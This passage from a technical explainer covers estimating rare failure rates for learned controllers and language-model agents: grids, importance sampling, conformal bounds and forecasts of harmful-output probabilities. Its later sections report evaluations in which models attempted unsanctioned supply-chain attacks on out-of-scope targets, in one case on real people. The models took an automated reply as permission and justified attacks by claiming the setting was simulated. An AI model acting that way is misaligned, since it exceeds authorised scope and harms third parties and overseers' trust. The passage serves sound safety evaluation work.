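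The premise about the input model is often doubtful too. As described earlier, a 20% error in one standard deviation changed A's failure probability by a factor of 13.5. Exhaustive search doesn't need a density, but somebody still has to choose the range it covers. Bak and Tran's analysis, for example, covers every direction from which an intruder could approach but excludes intruders that turn. When the input model is weak, it makes sense to search a wide range first and then decide which failures are too unlikely to matter. An engineer can often judge whether a particular failure is plausible without being able to write down a distribution over all inputs.

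If an opponent chooses the inputs, the third premise fails and a worst-case test is the right one. Whether the premise about the budget holds depends on how fast the simulator is. The grid for controller B takes about eight minutes at a millisecond per run, which gives the tester no reason to leave anything out, but it takes almost a year at a minute per run.

Even with a limited budget, likelihood should not be the only criterion for choosing tests. Common failures tend to show up in ordinary trials without a dedicated search. After a first round of operational testing, searching for rarer and more severe failures may prevent more harm than repeating the same tests. The argument supports weighting by expected harm where disturbances are natural and measured, but gives no reason to drop exhaustive methods where they are feasible.

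### Proofs that produce probabilities

A verifier can also use an input model. It divides the inputs into boxes and proves some safe and others unsafe, leaving the rest undecided. The failure probability is at least the total probability of the unsafe boxes, and at most that total plus the probability of the undecided ones. Suppose the verifier proves that controller A is safe when e₁ is below 3.9 and fails when e₁ is above 4.1. A's failure probability is then between 2.1 and 4.8 in 100,000. Reducing the undecided strip to between 3.95 and 4.05 narrows the bounds to 2.6 and 3.9 in 100,000. These bounds have no sampling error and cannot miss a failure region, but their accuracy depends on the input model.

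*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reports such bounds for three ACAS Xu networks. Within an hour, the method bounded the share of inputs that violated a property to within 0.7%, whereas an exact calculation took at least four hours. The method counted all inputs in the region equally. A margin of 0.7% is also far too wide to certify a failure rate of one in a million. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) reports a later comparison on ACAS Xu networks, in which its method mostly obtained tighter bounds than one earlier tool and a second earlier tool ran out of time on every test. These networks have only five inputs each and decide one step at a time.

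For a vehicle with a camera, researchers usually replace the camera and the network that reads its images with a statistical model of their errors, and then apply proofs to the rest of the loop. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, did this for a car that brakes when it detects an obstacle:

1. Record how often the detector recognises the obstacle at different distances, and divide the distances into bins.
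2. For each bin, calculate a confidence interval for the chance of detection. With 40 bins, each interval needs 99.875% confidence for all of them to hold together with 95% confidence.
3. Widen the intervals, because the chance of detection also changes within a bin. A curve fitted to all the data supplies the amount.
4. Combine the intervals with a model that covers every way the car could move, and calculate the lowest and highest possible probability of avoiding a collision.

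The experiment tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11 and 181,000 recorded detection results. In 500 separate braking runs, which started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times. The calculated range agreed with this result for every bin width tested. A simpler model, which used the average detection rate in each bin without a confidence interval, did not agree with it for any bin width.

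The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve does not understate how much detection varies within a bin. The model also treats each image as a new draw that depends only on the car's current state, and a detector that misses the same obstacle in image after image would violate this assumption. A car that crashes in 66% of its runs is also an easy test, because a range narrow enough to be useful at that crash rate may be far too wide for a rare failure.

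Averaging over different conditions can be just as misleading. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) studied TaxiNet, a network Boeing developed to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. The table gives the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far within 40 time steps, if it has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing along it.

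| Light during the run | Highest probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

The single model overstates the risk in daylight tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. An airport that allows the system only in bright light needs the bright-light figure.

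Watson and colleagues calculate the effect of each 20-step period once and combine the results for any sequence, which took about 80 seconds. For an unknown sequence, they use an upper bound. If no period adds an error probability above ε, k periods add at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 3%, the bound for ten periods is 26%. Their model uses average error rates without confidence intervals, an approach that failed in Cleaveland and colleagues' braking test, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

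### Error bounds that vary with the state

*Conformal prediction* turns recorded errors into a bound without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose a tester records the largest perception error in each of 1,500 runs and sorts the results. If a new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its largest error has at least a 95% chance of being no greater than the 1,426th smallest. A reachability program can then use that value as the error limit when it calculates every state the vehicle could reach.

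When errors are large in only a few places, a single error limit is looser than necessary everywhere else. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the states into regions, each with its own limit. For a mountain car that estimates its position from blurred images, using seven regions instead of limits that vary over time reduced the total size of the reachable sets from 5.51 to 4.36, but increased the calculation time from 48 hours to 256.

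They also analysed a small racing car that steers around a corner using laser measurements. The analysis program follows many possible branches of a run and merges similar ones when there are too many. With at most 25 branches at each step, it proved in 49 hours that the car stays at least 9 centimetres from the walls. With 100 branches, it proved 21 centimetres in 109 hours. With 500, it took 336 hours and proved no greater distance.

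These proofs hold with 95% confidence, so up to 5% of runs may have errors beyond the limits. Not all of those runs would end in a crash, but the proof doesn't rule one out. To guarantee 99.9999%, the tester would need at least 999,999 recorded runs, because a shorter sorted list doesn't contain the required position. Like plain sampling, conformal prediction needs more data the rarer the event is, in direct proportion. It adds a proof that covers every state within the limits, including combinations of errors that never occurred in the recordings.

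### Linking simulated scenarios to the road

Manufacturers often test vehicles on types of scenario, such as merging or an obstacle ahead. If they know how often each type occurs in use, they can combine the failure rates for each type into an overall rate, as described earlier for kinds of input violation. Zhao and colleagues add a check on the simulator called *risk estimation fidelity*. A simulator passes if its estimated failure rate is within a tolerance of the rate estimated on the road, with a stated level of confidence.

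In their invented example, 500 scenarios on the road produce 17 near-misses, a rate of 3.4%, and 2,000 in the simulator produce 45, or 2.25%. They calculate 83% confidence that the two rates are within the tolerance of 2 percentage points, which is below the required 95%. After improvements, the simulator produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs and just passes. The team then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimates a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

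That interval is much narrower than the road evidence justifies. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with rates from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and further simulation can't reduce that uncertainty. The check is also of little use for rare failures. If neither the road tests nor the simulator produces any collisions, the two estimates agree, even if the simulator leaves out the main cause of collisions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding evidence about how well the simulator represents the physics.

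### Which method answers which question

The costs below come from the examples in this and earlier sections, and a different controller or simulator could change them greatly.

| Method | Question it answers | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense grid | Does any failure region of a given size exist? | 500,000 runs for two inputs, over 10¹⁸ for six | The tester knows the smallest size that matters |
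| Neural-network verification | Can one decision of the network break a rule? | Minutes to hours for small networks | The rule captures what safety requires |
| Reachability analysis | Can any run in a given range end in failure? | Days for some small vehicles | The model covers all possible motions and errors |
| Attack or debug testing | Can the tester find a failure? | From a few runs to thousands of processor hours | The search is strong enough |
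| Adaptive stress testing | Which failure is likeliest? | 1,000 to 2,000 runs per scenario | The input model ranks disturbances correctly |
| Plain sampling | How often does the controller fail? | About 100/P runs for a 10% error | The input model and simulator match deployment |
| Importance sampling | How often does a rarely failing controller fail? | About 450 runs for controller A | The proposal also reaches every important failure region |
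| Proof with a perception model | Between what limits does the failure probability lie? | 181,000 detection results for the braking car | Errors depend only on the modelled state |
| Conformal bounds with reachability | Is the vehicle safe in at least 95% of runs? | 4,000 recorded runs and 48 to 336 hours | New runs come from the same source as the recorded ones |

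## Rare failures of language models and agents

A language model reads a text called the *prompt* and writes its output one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model run in a loop. It can run programs or browse the web, and the results become part of its next prompt. An agent is therefore a learned controller that reads text instead of sensor readings.

Testing language models and agents raises the same problem as testing trucks, on a much larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that models process billions of prompts a day after release, whereas test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands. Suppose one prompt in a million leads to a failure. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures, but a service that answers a billion prompts a day would fail about 1,000 times daily.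 By the 3/n rule, 1,000 answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3 million failures a day for that service.

### Unusual prompts and unlikely outputs

A model usually picks each token at random, using probabilities that it calculates from the text so far. The same prompt can therefore produce a safe output many times and then a harmful one. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's *elicitation probability*, written e(x) here, as the probability that its output shows a given behaviour. If p(x) is the probability of receiving prompt x, the failure probability of one request is

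P(F) = Σ p(x)e(x), summed over all prompts x.

A failure can be rare because the prompt is unusual or because the output is an unlikely response to an ordinary prompt. For example, two hypothetical chatbots could both fail once in a million requests. Chatbot C always fails on one prompt in a million and never on any other, while Chatbot D has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given prompt.

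A tester could send an ordinary prompt to C a billion times without seeing a failure, whereas the same experiment on D would produce about 1,000 failures. Once someone finds C's bad prompt, the developers can reproduce the failure and block the prompt, but an attacker who finds it first will succeed on every attempt. Blocking prompts doesn't make D safer, and an attacker needs about a million attempts however the prompt is worded.

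In 2024, Wu and Hilton estimated how often random prompts would make a language model produce a particular token. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the prompt alone determined whether the target token appeared. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), Wu and Hilton used importance sampling, with proposal distributions over prompts built using gradients and random search. The problem is mathematically the same as testing a fixed controller under random disturbances. But the prompts were synthetic and the "failure" was a single token, so the events they studied were very different from the failures that worry chatbot developers.

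### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues start from the observation that a test contains useful information even if every output was safe. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will probably look harmless when a tester tries it once, but it is much closer to failure than a prompt with a probability of 1 in a billion. Their method measures these small probabilities and extrapolates the highest ones to a larger number of prompts:

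1. Draw m test prompts, for example 1,000, from the distribution expected in deployment.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability e of each prompt.
3. Convert each e to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln e), which increases with e.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share of test prompts that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest score, 2/m for the next, and so on.
5. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln(share) = aψ + b.
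6. To forecast the highest score among n deployment prompts, set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ.
7. Convert the score back to a probability, e = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which also supplied the formula for extrapolating sensor errors. Fitting a line means assuming that the scores have shape ξ = 0, which makes their tail exponential. Jones and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect this, but ten points are too few to test it.

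If we write e as 10⁻ᶻ, then on the fitted line every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies z by the same factor. For example, if the top 1% of test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (z = 6) and the top 0.1% have at least 1 in 10,000 (z = 4), the factor is 2/3.

| Number of prompts | z | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million (measured) |
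| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would probably have seen no failure. By this forecast, though, a million prompts are likely to include one that fails about once in every 15 attempts. If the second measurement had been z = 4.5 instead of 4, that forecast failure rate would have been 1.3%, so a small error in the test data can change the result by a factor of five.

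The same line gives the share of deployment prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Jones and colleagues also use it to estimate the chance of at least one failure among n outputs, which can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

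The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. One in three is still a high rate for the more dangerous kind of error, since an underestimate could persuade a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, and 28% of forecasts missed by more than a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those misses averaged at least 3.5 powers of ten. Most of them probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in percentage points was always below 2.

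In most of these tests, the behaviour was one fixed harmful sentence. The probability of an exact sentence can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without generating any text, so measuring even tiny values takes little compute. But a model can convey the same information in other words, which this calculation misses. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they generated at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The test required at least a million outputs, and 100 outputs per prompt can't measure probabilities much below 1%.

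The researchers also tested the method on prompts not written to cause harm. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant, for example, resisting a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's choice between two written answers may also differ from what it does as an agent.

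### When deployment prompts are different

The forecasts rely on test and deployment prompts coming from the same distribution. This held in the experiments because the same model wrote both sets using the same instructions. Real users change their requests over time, and people who want harmful output reword their requests when the model refuses. Jones and colleagues did not test the method under either kind of change.

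A random sample of real prompts can still mislead. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 comes from a small group of users who have found an effective way around the model's refusals. At a billion prompts a day, the group would send 100,000, but a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of their prompts. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary users, and the line would extrapolate the tail of those users' scores without accounting for the small group.

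How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three powers of ten, because checking each one required generating the larger set of prompts. They expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but going from 1,000 to a billion is six powers of ten. In an experiment on choosing between two models to write attack prompts, the forecasts tended to be too high, and this bias grew as they extrapolated further.

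### An altered copy of the model as the proposal

Yang and colleagues address the other source of rarity. They hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to a rare output. Their method is importance sampling, with a copy of the model as the proposal distribution. They alter the copy's weights so that the rare output becomes common:

1. Choose a *surrogate*, S, a quantity that rises as an output gets closer to the rare event and that is easy to calculate even when the event does not occur.
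2. Generate a batch of outputs from the copy.
3. Adjust the copy's weights to increase S − λR, where R measures how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original's.
4. If the importance weights in the batch become too uneven, raise λ to hold the copy closer to the original. If they are very even, lower it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then generate a fresh set of outputs and reweight them to estimate the probability of the event.

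An output's importance weight is a product over its tokens, so small differences between the original and the copy multiply. If the copy makes every token in a 50-token output 10% less likely than the original does, the weight is 194. For 1,000 tokens, it would be over 10⁴⁵. The penalty R is meant to prevent such large weights.

To check the estimates, Yang and colleagues needed rare events with known probabilities. Plain sampling would take about 100 billion outputs to measure a probability of one in a billion to within 10%. For their main test, they therefore chose as the event the appearance of a particular word anywhere in the output. At each step of an ordinary output, the model calculates a probability for that word even if it picks another. Adding up these probabilities until the word appears gives an estimate that is correct on average, so even outputs without the word provide information.

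The experiments covered more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For word events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the copy. Individual estimates were still rough. On the smaller model, with 128 outputs per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 powers of ten, or a factor of 16. That may be accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion one, but not to compare two similar models.

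The two models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the longest outputs in the main test were 50 tokens. A modern agent is far larger and may write many thousands of tokens in one task, so the importance weights would be much harder to control. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

Finding a surrogate may be even harder. For a word event, the word's probability is almost ideal. For an agent that gains access it should not have and then deletes a database, Yang and colleagues suggest using the probability of the delete command, since the failure can't happen without it. If the surrogate favours only one way of deleting data, the copy may hardly ever use the others, and the estimate will probably be too low. The same problem arises with the controller that also fails on the side nobody sampled, and it can't be detected from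 the weights within a batch, even when they are similar.

Neither method gives a deployment failure rate by itself. Jones and colleagues study how elicitation probabilities vary between prompts, while Yang and colleagues measure the probability for one prompt. Researchers could combine the methods, since Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a more efficient way to estimate elicitation probabilities.

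### A rate inside a built scenario

Tests of agents often report a much higher number, the share of runs that fail in situations the testers designed. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published an example by Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. The researchers gave OpenAI models a hacking challenge with a list of permitted targets. The most serious failure was an attempt to put malicious code into an open-source project not on the list. Other language models simulated the network and the people on it, so nobody was at risk.

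GPT-6 Astra failed in this way in 29.2% of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, but it was tested on fewer scenarios.

These percentages depend on how AISI built the scenarios. A language model wrote 100 of them, with guidance on which situations were likely to produce the behaviour. Most runs began with a summary of earlier work in which every permitted approach had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The researchers also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block such attacks. Some runs ended before the model could finish an attack, which would make the rates too low.

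Souly and colleagues tested Astra in the ten scenarios where it had most often gone out of bounds in early tests. Astra attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 when they added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions. This one sentence reduced Astra's rate by a factor of about six, more than the difference between Astra and Sol in the main test.

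The absence of a human user may also have mattered. In 82% of runs in those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action. A human could have refused, but Astra always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, it treated this reply as permission.

To turn a scenario rate into a deployment rate, a tester has to multiply it by the probability of the scenario, as in the sum over input violations. If one agent task in 100,000 resembles AISI's scenarios, a rate of 29.2% contributes about 3 failures per million tasks. If one in 10 million does, it contributes about 3 per 100 million. Both frequencies are invented, and AISI's test was not designed to measure the real one. The sum also needs terms for the other situations in which an agent might do something similar.

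Even the ranking of two models can depend on the scenarios, just as the ranking of controllers A and B reversed when the distribution of sensor errors changed. OpenAI states that in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software-security company Socket, cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks with 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's rate there was about 0.06%, hundreds of times lower than in AISI's test. The two tests covered different kinds of misconduct, so their results don't contradict each other.

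Souly and colleagues consider *simulation awareness* the main limitation of their results. Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real and sometimes justified an attack by saying they were simulated, so it might be more careful in deployment. But it also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the flaws it pointed out in the simulation did not exist.

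The behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in July 2026 in which another model, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. This shows that such a failure can happen, but its frequency is hard to estimate without a count of comparable runs that passed safely.

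High success rates need to be interpreted as carefully as high failure rates. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated company network in every run they completed (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The network had no security staff to respond, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

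### Each user's own mix of requests

A security company that gives its agents hacking challenges will meet conditions like AISI's far more often than an office that uses the same model to draft letters. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a model has no single reliability, because the weights p(x) in its failure probability differ between users.

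The figures below are invented and cover two models and two users. Of User 1's requests, 99% are for email drafts and 1% are tax questions. For User 2, 20% are for email drafts and 80% are tax questions.

| | Model X fails | Model Y fails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Tax questions | 5% | 2% |
| User 1's requests | 0.15% | 0.52% |
| User 2's requests | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Benchmark, half of each | 2.55% | 1.25% |

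The benchmark ranks Y first, which is right for User 2 but not for User 1. Model X fails User 2 about 27 times as often as User 1. Zhao considers most benchmarks closer to debug testing than to operational testing, because their designers pick hard tasks to expose weaknesses rather than to reflect how people use the models.

Users also differ in what they count as a failure. An email in the wrong tone may be useless to one person and acceptable to another. A task such as resolving a billing dispute may take several exchanges, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones, so treating the exchanges as independent trials would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Small changes in wording can also alter the output, so Zhao proposes measuring probabilistic robustness for each task over the different ways a user might phrase it.

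The article is a research proposal and has no new deployment data. Its basic point follows from the formula and is hard to dispute, but it is difficult to apply when failures are rare. A person who sends 20 requests a day would take 137 years to send a million, so their own history is too short to measure a one-in-a-million failure rate. The tester instead has to measure the failure rate for each type of request across many users, then weight those rates by how often the person makes each type of request. This works only if the same type of request is about equally risky whoever sends it.

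When a model's failures can harm people other than the user, the total harm across all users matters more than the failure rate for any one user. If a model helps one user in 10 million do something catastrophic, the other users' excellent experience does not reduce the harm to the victims. For this reason, Zhao separates reliability from safety and security, and says that safety and security need their own analysis.

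### Testing on samples of real requests

To estimate any of these weights, developers need data on what people ask. Jones and colleagues recommend building test sets from past usage or running a small trial before release. A developer can draw past requests at random, have the new model answer them, and grade the answers.

When a developer replays an old conversation with a new model, the user's later messages are still replies to the old model, and the user might have written something else to the new one. Controllers that learn from recordings have a similar weakness. For an agent, the developer also has to simulate the files and programs it works with, which is hard to do convincingly, as Astra's comments on AISI's simulation show. Past requests also leave out the new tasks that people try only as models improve.

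Public evidence on how people use agents is growing. AISI has published an analysis of 177,000 agent tools, meant to show what tasks agents now perform. Such data could help testers judge how common a scenario is, but it may not include rare and dangerous combinations of circumstances.

Even large samples reveal little about the rarest failures. In a note added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, OpenAI acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

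Grading introduces errors too. Suppose a model fails once in a million requests, and an automated judge wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 1,000. Among a million answers, the judge will flag about 1,000 acceptable ones and, on average, at most one real failure. People can review the flagged answers, but they won't see the failures it misses, so a judge that misses half of them halves the estimated failure rate.

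Developers can keep updating the forecast after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real prompts and using its growth to predict how much longer a model can run at low risk. The data would include new kinds of requests as people start to send them, but an attacker's first successful prompt may arrive before the forecast changes.
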